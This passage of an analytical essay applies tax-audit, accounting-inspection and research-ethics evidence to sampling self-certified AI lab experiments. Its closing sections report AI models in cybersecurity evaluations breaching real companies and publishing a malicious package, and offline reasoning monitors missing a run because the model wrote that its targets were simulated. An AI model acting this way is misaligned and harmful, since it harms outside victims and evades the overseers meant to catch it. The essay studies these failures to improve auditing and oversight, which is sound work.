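These rates also depend on the budget. The IRS began about 43,000 audits of people with incomes over $400,000 in fiscal 2025, which Taxgirl (2026) reports was 27% fewer than the year before. Revenue from examinations fell from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion, and CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* attributes the decline largely to staff cuts. A laboratory that wants to commit to a selection rate in advance therefore also has to protect its auditors' jobs.

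Although the IRS audits few returns, it projects that people pay about 85% of their taxes voluntarily and on time. It describes this rate as steady, but its projections for 2021 and 2022 rely largely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016 and assume that people still behave as they did then. They would mostly fail to show any decline in compliance since. A laboratory that measured its misclassification rate once and applied it to each new quarter's certifications would likewise see a steady rate even if the true rate had changed.

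The 2022 *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time, includes $514 billion in individual income tax. Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* shows that misreporting depends on whether someone else also reports the income. Employers report wages to the IRS and withhold tax from them, and people report wages with 99% accuracy. For income with little or no independent reporting, such as some income from farms, rent and sole proprietorships, the net misreporting rate is about 55%. That rate is the share of income missing from returns, not the share of people who cheat. These are still the latest figures because newer estimates are late.

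The pattern matches the Danish experiment, in which evasion was close to zero on income that others had already reported. The two American percentages alone do not prove that independent reporting causes honesty, because someone who runs a small farm also has more complicated accounts than someone with a salary, and some of the 55% is surely honest error. But GAO finds that accuracy is closely related to third-party reporting, and recommends that the IRS expand such reporting.

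### Fewer audits where logs can answer

The equivalent of a wage in a certification is an answer that the laboratory can confirm from records outside the researcher's control. Suppose such records can confirm every answer in 3,000 of the 4,000 certifications. In the other 1,000, at least one answer rests on the researcher's word, for example that none of the data concern dangerous capabilities.

Software can compare all 3,000 verifiable certifications with the logs and flag any conflict, so human audits of this group mainly check the software. If the auditors spend 187 of their 200 audits on the other 1,000 certifications, the selection rate there is 18.7% and the detection rate is 13%, enough to deter someone who would save three days by lying. The same 200 audits spread evenly over all 4,000 certifications gave a detection rate of only 3.5%.

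This is a large gain for no extra auditing, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that auditors recognise 70% of the errors in answers that cannot be checked against logs, where they have the least evidence. If they recognised only 50%, they would need about 260 audits to reach the same detection rate. The second is that the software works. Thirteen clean audits among the verifiable certifications would still be consistent with an error rate of about 20%, so the laboratory would have to test the software separately by giving it certifications that deliberately conflict with the logs.

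The division into risk groups also has to depend on the true answers, not on how the researcher describes the experiment. If ticking "no new data" moved a certification into the lightly audited group, researchers with something to hide would tick it. Where software can confirm an answer, the laboratory should rely on the software instead of the researcher.

### What people do after an audit

An audit can also change what someone reports in later years. Random audits are the best evidence on this, because people often attract a targeted audit in an unusual year and would have reported something different the next year anyway. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied random audits in the United Kingdom and found that people reported more tax for several years after an audit. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018) found a lasting increase in the United States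 as well, in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*

In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023) compared the revenue from US audits with their cost. They concluded that audits raise more by changing people's later behaviour than through the tax initially recovered. An agency that judges each audit by the revenue it brings in immediately will therefore do too few, and may choose the wrong ones.

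A laboratory would make a similar mistake if it valued its audits only by the misclassifications they find. Suppose each of the 2.8 findings a quarter corrects a misunderstanding that the researcher would otherwise have repeated once a quarter for a year. Each quarter's audits then prevent about 11 later errors, four times as many as they find. For this to work, the auditor has to explain which answer was wrong and why, since a researcher who learns only that she failed may not know what to change.

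The comparison with tax has limits, because most taxpayers are rarely audited and remember it when they are. A researcher in the invented laboratory is audited about once a quarter and may soon treat audits as routine. The first audit that finds a problem probably changes her behaviour more than a fifth clean result.

### What the score should predict

A risk score can predict either whether a return contains an error or how much tax is missing from it, and the choice affects who is audited. An agency that predicts errors will favour types of return on which small mistakes are common, while one that predicts missing tax will favour types on which mistakes are rarer but much larger.

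The choice affects fairness as well as revenue. The IRS does not collect information on taxpayers' race, but GAO has examined whether its selection methods could still affect groups differently. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, traced the higher audit rate of Black taxpayers partly to the choice of target. A score that does not use race can still produce such a disparity if the errors it is designed to detect are more common, or easier to predict, in one group's returns.

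GAO also points to an IRS pilot that measured success by revenue, which indicates the extent of noncompliance, not just its presence. GAO advised the IRS to consider additional measures when it reviews its automated selection.

A laboratory faces the same choice between selecting cases by the likelihood of a paperwork error and by the expected harm. The following example uses invented figures for two kinds of certification.

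| | Routine run on a small model | Newest model with a command line |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the certification is wrong | 5% | 1% |
| Repair work if it is wrong | half a day | 100 days |
| Expected repair work per certification | 0.025 days | 1 day |

Auditors using a score trained to find errors would choose the small models, where each audit is five times as likely to find one, while those using a score that predicts harm would choose the newest model, where the expected repair work per certification is 40 times as great. At 70% sensitivity, a half-day audit of a certification for the newest model saves up to 0.7 days of repair. An audit of a routine run saves less than ten minutes, though it may still be worthwhile for deterrence.

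The error score would also have a side effect like the one in the tax system. New employees probably make more mistakes on the form, while senior researchers have more access to the strongest models. Auditors who followed the error score would spend their time correcting newcomers' forms and rarely look at the experiments that could do the most damage. Newcomers would also accumulate more findings, so lookbacks would open still more of their certifications to audit.

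But harm is much harder to predict than error. The laboratory finds about three misclassifications a quarter, and most of them will have caused no harm, so there is almost no data for training a harm score. A practical compromise is to estimate the chance of error from past findings and multiply it by a severity that a safety team sets in advance for each kind of experiment. The severities will be guesses, but they will be explicit, so others can dispute them. A score that predicts only errors implicitly treats all errors as equally bad.

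Auditors who select cases by expected harm still need to know the overall misclassification rate. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2023) used tax data in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* to look for selection rules that find high-value cases and also produce an accurate estimate for the whole population. A laboratory can pursue both aims by giving experiments with high risk scores a greater chance of selection and applying the weighting described earlier.

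### How the PCAOB selects company audits

The PCAOB checks professional judgement after the fact by inspecting accounting firms' audits of public companies, and it reports how many audits it selected by each method. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), for example, inspectors reviewed 64 of the firm's audits. They chose 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a "target team" that concentrates on particular current topics reviewed the other four. The PCAOB bases its risk-based choices mainly on where it expects a material misstatement in a company's accounts. It makes the random choices to add unpredictability, so their purpose is closer to deterrence than to measurement.

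The main finding inspectors can make is a "Part I.A deficiency", which means that the firm signed its opinion without sufficient evidence. The next table adds up the results for the four largest firms from the Deloitte report, *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026). "Other selections" combines the random and target-team selections, assuming that the PCAOB does not count target-team selections as risk-based. The number of deficient risk-based selections in 2024 is approximate, calculated from that year's combined rate of 20%.

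| Inspection year | Deficient among risk-based selections | Deficient among other selections |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |
| 2024 | about 46 of 192 (24%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |
| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

Risk-based selection seems to find deficient audits more often. Over the three years combined, about 20% of the audits selected by risk were deficient, compared with about 10% of the others. The difference in 2023 could easily be due to chance, and the sixfold difference in 2025 depends on a single deficient audit among those not selected by risk.

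A twofold difference is much smaller than the ninefold difference in the earlier example, where the 400 high-scored certifications had a 10% error rate and the rest about 1%. If the laboratory's score were only as good as the PCAOB's selection, the high-scored group would contain about 15 of the 80 errors instead of 40. Auditing 150 certifications from that group and 50 from the rest would find between four and five misclassifications a quarter, compared with 11 in the earlier example and three from random audits. An even split of 100 and 100 would find about four, so the 150 and 50 split would gain less than one finding a quarter while halving the selection rate for the 3,600 other certifications.

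The comparison is somewhat unfair to the PCAOB, because its inspectors look for audits where a mistake would matter, not necessarily those where one is most likely. They may be choosing well by that standard even if their selections are only twice as likely to be deficient. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The PCAOB found deficiencies in 18 of the 64 Ernst & Young audits it inspected in 2024. In connection with those inspections, two companies revised their reports on internal controls, and one of them also restated its accounts.

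### Why the deficiency rate is not a population rate

Newspapers and firms usually quote a single deficiency rate for each firm. For 2025, the combined rate for the four largest firms was 8%, and Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, the next two largest firms inspected annually. Across all firms the PCAOB inspected, the rate fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, as Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* reports. Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026) reports that it fell again in 2025.

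The 39% deficiency rate for 2024 applies only to the inspected audits and cannot be extended to all company audits in the United States. Three-quarters of the selections at the largest firms are risk-based, which probably pushes the rate up. Inspectors also review only part of each audit, usually the most difficult part, so they may miss deficiencies elsewhere. The PCAOB warns that its selections are not a representative sample, and that results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms because the mix of audits changes.

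The random selections could in principle give a population rate, but there are too few of them. In 2025 all 12 random selections at Deloitte were free of Part I.A deficiencies, which is consistent with a deficiency rate of up to 22% across the firm's audits. Even if all 64 of the other selections at the four firms had been random, one deficiency among them would give a 95% interval from nearly zero to about 8%. At Ernst & Young Limited Corp., a small firm whose 2025 inspection covered three audits, the PCAOB described only a risk-based method, and it would have learned little from selecting one or two audits at random.

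### When the inspector changes

The fall from 20% to 8% in one year could mean that the firms improved or that the inspectors became more lenient. An attempt in Congress to abolish the PCAOB failed in 2025, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, has since replaced all but one of its board members. The PCAOB's budget is 9% smaller and its staff about 5% smaller, according to Canadian Accountant.

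CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that the improvement is implausibly large. Extending the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%. Firms can challenge a draft report before publication, and the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, which might mean that the board removed some findings after complaints. The post acknowledges that this is speculation because the process is confidential. The firms had been improving for two years before the board changed, so part of the decline is probably real.

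The episode shows that a laboratory can't tell from a falling rate of findings alone whether researchers are making fewer errors or auditors are catching fewer of them. If audit sensitivity dropped from 70% to 28%, a finding rate of 20% would fall to 8% without any change in the researchers' behaviour. Seeded test cases can separate the two explanations because their error rate is known. If auditors still recognise 70% of the seeded errors, the improvement is probably real. The laboratory could also publish the number of findings before and after appeals, so that staff can see whether managers are removing findings.

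The PCAOB now plans to focus less on individual audits. According to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, its chair wants inspections to focus more on firms' systems of quality control, the procedures by which a firm checks its own work. On November 2, 2026, the SEC approved amendments to the rule that requires those systems. The rule takes effect on December 15 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026).

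A good argument for this approach is that one faulty procedure can spoil hundreds of audits, just as one misconfigured environment can make 40 certifications wrong, and repairing the procedure is more efficient than finding the errors one at a time. But inspectors can only learn whether a system works by examining its output. A laboratory that tested its form, firewall and automatic checks but stopped examining individual certifications would not notice when researchers found a way around all three.

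## Studies that checked researchers' own classifications and data

The closest parallel to a self-certified experiment comes from research on people. In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB) reviews such research. The full board discusses riskier studies, while a single experienced member can approve many others in an expedited review. Studies in certain low-risk categories, such as an anonymous survey of adults, are exempt and need neither review. Some universities let researchers decide for themselves that a study is exempt and start without waiting for a check.

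### Who decides that a study is exempt

HHS, the US health department, allows investigators to make this decision alone, but its Office for Human Research Protections recommends against it because they have a conflict of interest. The office says it could accept an arrangement nearly identical to self-certification, in which the investigator answers yes-or-no questions on a checklist, files it with supporting documents, and starts immediately, before anyone has read it. The office considers whether this procedure leads to correct decisions the key issue, but it sets no required accuracy.

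Universities differ on who can exempt a study. Georgetown University's *Exempt Research* allows only IRB staff to do so. UC Irvine's *IRB Review of Human Subjects Research* (2022) lets researchers confirm some exemptions themselves, but not if they recruit prisoners, work abroad or have a financial interest to disclose. Somebody else could check whether most of these exclusions apply.

Iowa State University's *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) describes more thorough checks. The researcher fills in an online form, and software certifies the study if the answers qualify. She must also submit a written description of the study, and the university revokes the certification if the description contradicts her answers. The university may later select the study for monitoring, which involves a questionnaire and a short meeting. It plans to scale back or drop the written description once it has confirmed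 that the form works.

Comparing two statements by the same person can catch someone who misread a question, but not someone who lies consistently. An AI laboratory has an advantage because its computers can log what an experiment did, while a university usually has no independent record of what an interviewer asked.

Iowa State University's *PI Self-Assessment* (2019) lists common findings from monitoring exempt studies. Most are changes that researchers made after the exemption, such as adding a vulnerable group or asking about a new topic. A machine learning experiment that runs for weeks can also change after it is certified. An auditor who compares the certification only with the configuration at launch would miss such changes, so the comparison should cover the whole run. Software could also prompt researchers for a new certification whenever a configuration change contradicts an earlier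 answer.

### Wisconsin's self-certification tool

The University of Wisconsin-Madison released a narrower self-certification tool in 2013. It covers quality improvement projects, such as a hospital ward trying a new handover routine, and certifies that a project is not research, which is different from certifying that it is exempt. Before the tool was released, these decisions took up a full-time reviewer, according to *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* (2017). Formal submissions fell by 30% in the first year and by another 30% in the second, which would leave about half the original number.

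The fall shows how much review work the tool saved, but part of it could have come from people wrongly certifying projects that needed review. The 2017 article mentions a few such mistakes, which staff discovered because another office stopped the projects and sent them back. These cases don't provide an error rate, because other offices see only the projects that need something from them. The article reports no audit of the certificates. The University of Central Florida (UCF) credits Wisconsin's tool as the source of its own. UCF's *How to complete the IRB QA/QI/Program Evaluation Self-Certification Tool* warns users that the university may select their projects for a random audit.

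University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How to complete the Self-Certification Tool* contains seven questions. Some would be easy to audit, such as whether the project tests an experimental drug or is funded as a research study. An auditor would rarely find a document that contradicts the answer to another question, which is whether the project would go ahead even if the people running it gained nothing professionally.

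A researcher who gives a disqualifying answer sees a message that the certification is not valid. The instructions then refer her to a chart for guidance, and to the office if the chart doesn't help her answer "in a way that indicates the project is not research". Many of these people will have misread a question, but the wording also encourages others to try different answers until the form accepts them. A laboratory should keep a record of every attempt, because a certification that passed only after the researcher changed an answer is a good candidate for risk-weighted selection.

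The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Updated QI/Program Evaluation Self-Certification Tool* (2026) announces new guidance for each question, and the university is piloting a second tool for other projects that may fall outside the rules. The university's *IRB Review Requirements and Application Types* warns that a journal may refuse to accept a self-certification as proof that a project needed no approval, so people who plan to publish have a reason to get a formal decision first.

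### A pilot that compared the form with the board

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US federal agencies and institutions that receive federal research funding, tested a similar form between 2014 and 2017. Ten universities volunteered 542 studies. For each one, an investigator answered questions in an online "wizard", which worked out whether the study was exempt, and the university's IRB reviewed the study independently. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* reports that the wizard's result matched the IRB's for 81% of the 264 studies that went all the way through the form.

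The article, whose authors helped to develop the wizard, suggests that agreement might have been as high as 94%. That figure sets aside at least 10 disagreements where the university had stricter rules than the government, and up to 23 where the investigator may have misunderstood the exempt categories. Setting aside the 10 is fair, but an audit of self-certifications should count misunderstandings as errors. If only the 10 are set aside, agreement is about 85%. The article does not report in how many of the roughly 50 disagreements the wizard exempted a study that the IRB would have reviewed.

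Fewer than half of the 542 studies got through the form. The wizard flagged about 30% for reasons such as the involvement of children, and another 120 (22%) because the answers suggested that investigators had trouble with the official definitions of "research" and "human subjects". AI researchers may find "internet access" or "dangerous capabilities" just as hard to define.

The wizard also failed to screen properly for sensitive information, such as reports of crime or drug use, when researchers collected data that could identify people. A researcher could therefore answer every question truthfully and still receive an exemption in error, and an auditor who only checked the answers against the facts would miss the error. In some audits of machine learning experiments, the auditor should therefore decide which risk class the experiment belongs in before looking at the form.

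Because an IRB reviewed every study anyway, investigators apparently had nothing to gain from a false answer. The pilot therefore measured how well they understood the form more than how honest they would be if a convenient answer let them start immediately. In real applications, investigators do seem somewhat inclined to seek the lightest review. An IRB official told Young, who reports on research ethics boards, that investigators generally want the least oversight, and that about 10% of the studies they submit as exempt might not qualify. The 10% figure is one office's informal estimate and excludes any errors the office missed.

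Investigators took less than 15 minutes on average to complete the form. If each of the invented laboratory's 4,000 certifications a quarter took a full 15 minutes, they would take 125 working days in total, more than the 100 days that auditors spend checking 200. Shortening the form might therefore save more time than speeding up the audit.

### How often reviewers misclassify studies

Agreement with an IRB is a good test only if the IRB is usually right. Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, using 313 protocols (written study plans). Nine local boards and one central board at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had already assigned each protocol to a level of review. The team worked out the correct level for each protocol using the Office for Human Research Protections' published decision charts.

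| Level of review the board used | Protocols | Agreement with the official charts |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | 140 | 97.8% |
| Expedited | 113 | 93.8% |
| Exempt | 60 | 75% |

Ten of the 60 exempt protocols (17%) should have had a review, six of them an expedited review and four a review by the full board. The other five disagreements probably involved projects that were not human-subjects research, since exemption is the lightest category for human-subjects studies. VA investigators have no authority to exempt their own studies, so these errors occurred in a system where someone else already made the decision.

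Because the sample is small, the exact 95% interval for the 17% runs from about 8% to 29%, and it would be wider if protocols from the same board tended to share errors. The charts also require some interpretation, so a few of the ten may be matters of opinion.

Missed reviews are concentrated in the lightest class partly because of how the classes are defined. The full board is the highest level, so a protocol wrongly sent there can only have had too much review. Conversely, a laboratory that audits only self-certified experiments will never see one that waited for a review it didn't need. To count those, auditors would also have to sample the review queue.

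If researchers in the invented laboratory misclassified 17% of their certifications, about 670 a quarter would be wrong instead of 80, and 200 random audits would find about 23 errors instead of three. The 2% error rate used in the earlier examples may therefore be too low for a form that relies heavily on judgement. Researchers would probably make fewer errors on simple facts, such as which model they used.

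Hall and colleagues' result also affects how to interpret the wizard's 81%. A perfect wizard would have agreed with only 75% of the exemptions that the VA boards granted, so disagreement with an IRB doesn't show that the wizard was wrong. A fairer test would have a third person judge the disputed cases without knowing which answer came from the wizard.

Other evidence suggests that reviewers can be a weak standard. *Much Remains for IRBs to Learn About Performance Measurement* cites an analysis of 104 protocols that 20 IRBs had approved. Only 20% satisfied all eight federal criteria for approval, and 57% of the reviews did not address the comparison of risks and benefits. A study can be acceptable even if its reviewers skipped that comparison, so this probably reflects the quality of the reviews more than the quality of the studies.

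A laboratory should have two experienced reviewers independently classify the same sample of experiments before it penalises anyone for misclassification. If the reviewers disagree about one in six, the laboratory's rules are too vague to separate careless researchers from careful ones. If each reviewer spends half a day on each experiment, a sample of 60 would take 60 working days between them. That is a lot of time, but the laboratory would only need to repeat the exercise after a major change to the rules.

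### Audits of research data

Auditors have also checked the data that researchers report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began auditing clinical research in 1977. Glick reports in *Much Needs to Be Done to Reduce Inappropriate Research Practices* that the incidence of serious deficiencies in clinical trials fell from 12% to 6% by 1989. He adds that deficiencies also fell markedly over seven years in trials sponsored by the National Cancer Institute, where other researchers did the auditing.

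Glick credits the audits with both improvements, but he mentions no comparison group of unaudited trials, and clinical research may have changed in other ways over those years. As with the PCAOB's inspections, a falling deficiency rate can also mean that auditors have become more lenient. Glick himself has argued for data audits since the 1970s. Even so, the cancer trials are encouraging for AI laboratories, which would also have to use colleagues as auditors.

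In 1993 Glick asked 15 biotechnology companies about audits of their unregulated research. Nine had commissioned audits voluntarily. In eight of those companies the auditors found questionable practices that were not fraud, and in two of the eight they also found fraud. The survey was very small, but its results fit the expectation that an audit will find more carelessness than deceit.

Glick had estimated a year earlier that audits costing 1% of research spending would halve the share of research that involves questionable practices. The invented laboratory's 200 audits take a similar share of its researchers' working time, about 0.8%. But the halving was a forecast, and a laboratory should not plan on it.

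NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to submit a checklist with each paper, in which they declare, for example, whether they report error bars and describe the computing resources they used. A reviewer can check both answers by reading the paper. Checking whether the code produces the reported results takes much longer, because someone has to run it.

NeurIPS authors may also have less reason to answer dishonestly than researchers who certify their own experiments. They can answer "no" on the checklist and explain why, while a researcher who certifies an experiment honestly may have to wait two weeks for review. Even very accurate conference checklists would therefore be weak evidence that researchers certify their experiments truthfully.

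### A simulation of random audits

Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, simulated how audits might affect a whole field. Their model has 100 labs, each with an effort level e between 1 and 100. Labs that make more effort test fewer hypotheses but produce fewer false positives, which are findings of effects that don't exist. The chance that a lab accepts a false hypothesis is

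0.8 / (1 + 0.2e).

The false positive rate is 5% at the starting effort of 75 and 67% at the minimum effort of 1. Labs with the most positive findings are more likely to produce "child" labs, which inherit their effort level. Careless labs publish more, so they have more children and carelessness spreads. Without audits, the false positive rate rose to its maximum in 99.8% of the simulations.

In the model, auditors pick a random lab with at least 50 papers at regular intervals and examine its entire record. The lab closes if its false positive rate is in the worst third. The model also assumes that an audited lab and its parent and child labs permanently raise their effort by 5 points. When 1.94% of papers were audited, 95% of the simulations avoided the collapse in quality.

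The abstract also reports a fall from 30.2 to 12.3 false positives per 100 papers. This result came from a separate set of simulations, not from auditing 1.94% of papers. Auditors in the separate set looked for visible mistakes instead of false positives and audited a quarter as often. Audited labs raised their effort by 1 point and related labs by half a point. Only 53% of these simulations avoided the collapse. Their results varied widely, with 95% intervals of 12.3 to 41.5 false positives without audits and 4.2 to 34.9 with them.

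Barnett and colleagues tested their assumptions by changing them one at a time. The next table shows the results with 1.35% of papers audited.

| Assumption | Simulations that avoided the collapse |
|---|---|
| Standard model: effort rises by 5, worst third close | 71% |
| Effort does not rise after an audit | 0.4% |
| Effort rises by 1 | 100% |
| Effort rises by 10 | 9% |
| No labs close | 90% |
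| Effort rises only in the audited lab | 5% |
| Effort rises only in its parent and child labs | 43% |
| Labs start with an effort of 50 instead of 75 | 0% |

If audits don't change effort, they achieve almost nothing. The collapse is avoided in two of 500 simulations, compared with one of 500 without audits, even though auditors keep closing bad labs. When no labs close but effort rises, the audits work better than in the standard model. The benefit therefore comes from the increase in effort, which Barnett and colleagues assumed, so their simulation cannot show whether audits make researchers more careful.

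The size of the response also matters, because labs that raise their effort by 10 points publish so much less that careless competitors replace them. Similarly, in an AI laboratory that promotes people for the number of experiments they finish, a researcher who became much more careful after an audit could fall behind colleagues who hadn't changed.

The results for related labs suggest that audits work largely through their effect on people who hear about them. The paper states that the audited lab's own improvement matters more, but the figures in its table show the opposite. The improvement in related labs is also an assumption built into the model. That assumption is more plausible within one company, where news of an audit spreads quickly.

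Some of the model's other assumptions favor audits. A lab's improvement never fades, even though nobody audits the same lab twice. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a real lab would have a reason to relax once it knew it was safe. The random tax audits described earlier raised reporting for several years, which makes a lasting response believable, though not a permanent one. Audits in the model always failed when labs started at low effort, which suggests that audits can preserve good habits but not restore them. If that is right, a laboratory should start auditing on the day it introduces self-certification.

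The 1.94% is also not comparable to the 5% selection rate in the invented laboratory, because each simulated audit covers at least 50 papers, and Barnett and colleagues budget a month of an auditor's time for every ten. The equivalent in the invented laboratory would be to choose 10 of the 200 researchers and check all 20 certifications from each. This also takes 200 audits, but someone who falsified everything would have a 5% chance of being caught, compared with 51% when the audits are spread across the laboratory.

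However, a full record is better for judging a person. When the simulated auditors included labs with as few as 25 papers, they closed some good labs by chance, and the share of simulations that avoided the collapse fell from 71% to 40%. A laboratory can get both advantages by spreading its random audits widely and using a lookback before deciding on a serious penalty.

Barnett and colleagues propose a trial with five to ten real labs. That would be enough labs to learn how researchers react to an audit and how long an audit takes, but far too few to measure whether audits make researchers more careful.

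## Reviews of past experiments at AI developers in 2026

It is unclear whether any AI developer lets researchers certify their own experiments and then audits a sample of the certifications. Anthropic's posts about its incidents in July and August 2026 mention no such arrangement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review before internal deployment and offline monitoring during training and evaluations, but neither is this kind of audit.

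Anthropic has, however, published several reviews of past runs. They resemble retrospective audits because someone later compared a statement that people had relied on, such as that the runs had no internet access, with the records.

### Six runs among 141,006

Anthropic uses capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well its models could carry out a cyberattack. In these exercises, a model has to break into another machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what went wrong in three exercises from an outside company, Irregular. Neither company knew that the exercises had an open internet connection.

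In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In a run of another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

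Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and identified all three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins, so without the review they might never have been discovered.

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, sometimes in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. This is the closest real example of sampled retrospective audits, and it found none of the six runs. Anthropic does not give the size of the sample, but the arithmetic suggests that almost any sample of a practical size would probably have missed them. The table assumes that a reviewer recognises every bad run in the sample.

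| Share of the 141,006 runs sampled | Runs examined | Chance of including at least one of the six | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 39% | about 55,000 | 95% | 13% |
| 97.5% | about 137,500 | nearly 100% | 95% |

A clean 1% sample would also have given little reassurance because, by the rule of three, 1,410 clean runs are consistent with up to 300 bad ones among the 141,006. Someone who wants to warn every victim needs the last column, which in practice means examining every run.

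The last column matters less if auditors follow up on what they find. All of the incidents came from the same partner's exercises, so a reviewer who found one bad run and then checked everything else from that partner would have found the others. Clustering can also make the first bad run harder to find. The six bad runs came from only three exercises, so if Anthropic had picked 1% of the exercises and read every run of each, its chance of including a bad run would have been about 3% instead of 6%.

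Auditing the certification would have been easier than searching for attacks, because the statement "no internet access" was false for every run with an open connection, whether or not the model did any harm. If, hypothetically, 1,000 of the runs had an open connection, a 1% sample would include about ten of them on average, and almost certainly at least one. With only 100 such runs, the chance of including at least one would still be 63%. The auditor would have to check the network settings, though, because the transcript wouldn't show an open connection that the model never tried to use.

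Anthropic later ran monitors over recent internal evaluations and found various misconfigurations that models had used, but none that had led to a compromise of outside systems. Faulty conditions seem more common than serious harm, so a modest sample is more likely to catch them, and an auditor who finds one can have it repaired before anything worse happens. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation, which is better than finding faults afterwards.

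### The transcripts that the July scan missed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident. To disclose the first three quickly, Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Staff discovered the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The set included a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems, which brought the total to seven runs.

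The July review therefore had an incomplete sampling frame, and the January run went unnoticed for about seven months. The gap surfaced when Anthropic had to prepare records for an outsider. A laboratory could get a similar check with little effort by asking someone who did not compile the list of experiments to compile it again from another source, such as processor usage records, and then comparing the two lists.

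Anthropic next widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, logs of agents started by other agents, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%). Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

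The two-stage scan provides much stronger evidence than a clean sample, but it depends on the sensitivity of both stages. If the first stage flags 90% of bad transcripts and the second recognises 90% of those, the scan misses 19%. Finding four known incidents again is a weak test of sensitivity, because a scan with a sensitivity of only 47% would still find all four about one time in twenty. The test may be weaker still because the scan's designers already knew what those incidents looked like.

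Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts would not help much either. If people read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, up to 0.1% of the discarded transcripts, or about 472,000, could still contain one. Testing the scan on seeded incidents is far more informative. If the scan catches all 60 realistic incidents seeded as a test, its sensitivity is at least 95%, with 95% confidence, provided that real incidents are no harder to recognise.

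### Screening everything instead of sampling

No human team could have done this work, since reviewing the 9.2 million flagged transcripts alone would have taken 4.6 million working days at half a day each. If software can read every record, a laboratory can examine every certification and only has to choose which of the software's flags a person should review.

Suppose the invented laboratory runs a program over all 4,000 certifications in a quarter, and it flags half of the 80 wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. That gives 40 correct flags and 196 false ones. If auditors examine all 236 and recognise 70% of the wrong certifications among them, they find 28, ten times as many as in 200 random audits, for 18% more work. The detection rate rises from 3.5% to 35%, well above the 13% needed to deter someone who would save three days by lying.

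But 35% is an average, and the rate is much lower for a researcher who knows what the program misses. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three July incidents. New monitors that block a model's actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Offline monitors that read the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 run, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the run as having no real consequences.

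A certification form with a box for comments carries the same risk. A program that reads the researcher's explanation along with the logs may accept the explanation, so it should compare the logs with her answers before reading it. The laboratory should also randomly audit some of the certifications that the program passed. With a limit of 200 audits, it could audit 160 flagged certifications and 40 chosen at random from the rest, and would still find about 19 misclassifications.

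People can also make the monitor's mistake. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a model failure, partly because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew this judgment in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model usually continued its attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said.

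The July review got the basic facts of the three incidents right within days, but correcting its account of the cause took weeks more. A laboratory can similarly split each audit into two decisions. It can quickly decide whether the certification was wrong and move the experiment to the right tier, then take longer to decide whether the researcher was mistaken, careless or lying. Only the second decision should affect penalties, and the researcher's own account of what she believed is not enough to settle it.

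### Re-certifying the training environments

Anthropic's freeze on its training environments in April 2026 came closer to an audit of certifications. During the freeze, the people responsible for each environment had to test and repair it, and every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could be used in training again. Anthropic also rebuilt the review process and wrote a specification that all environments had to meet.

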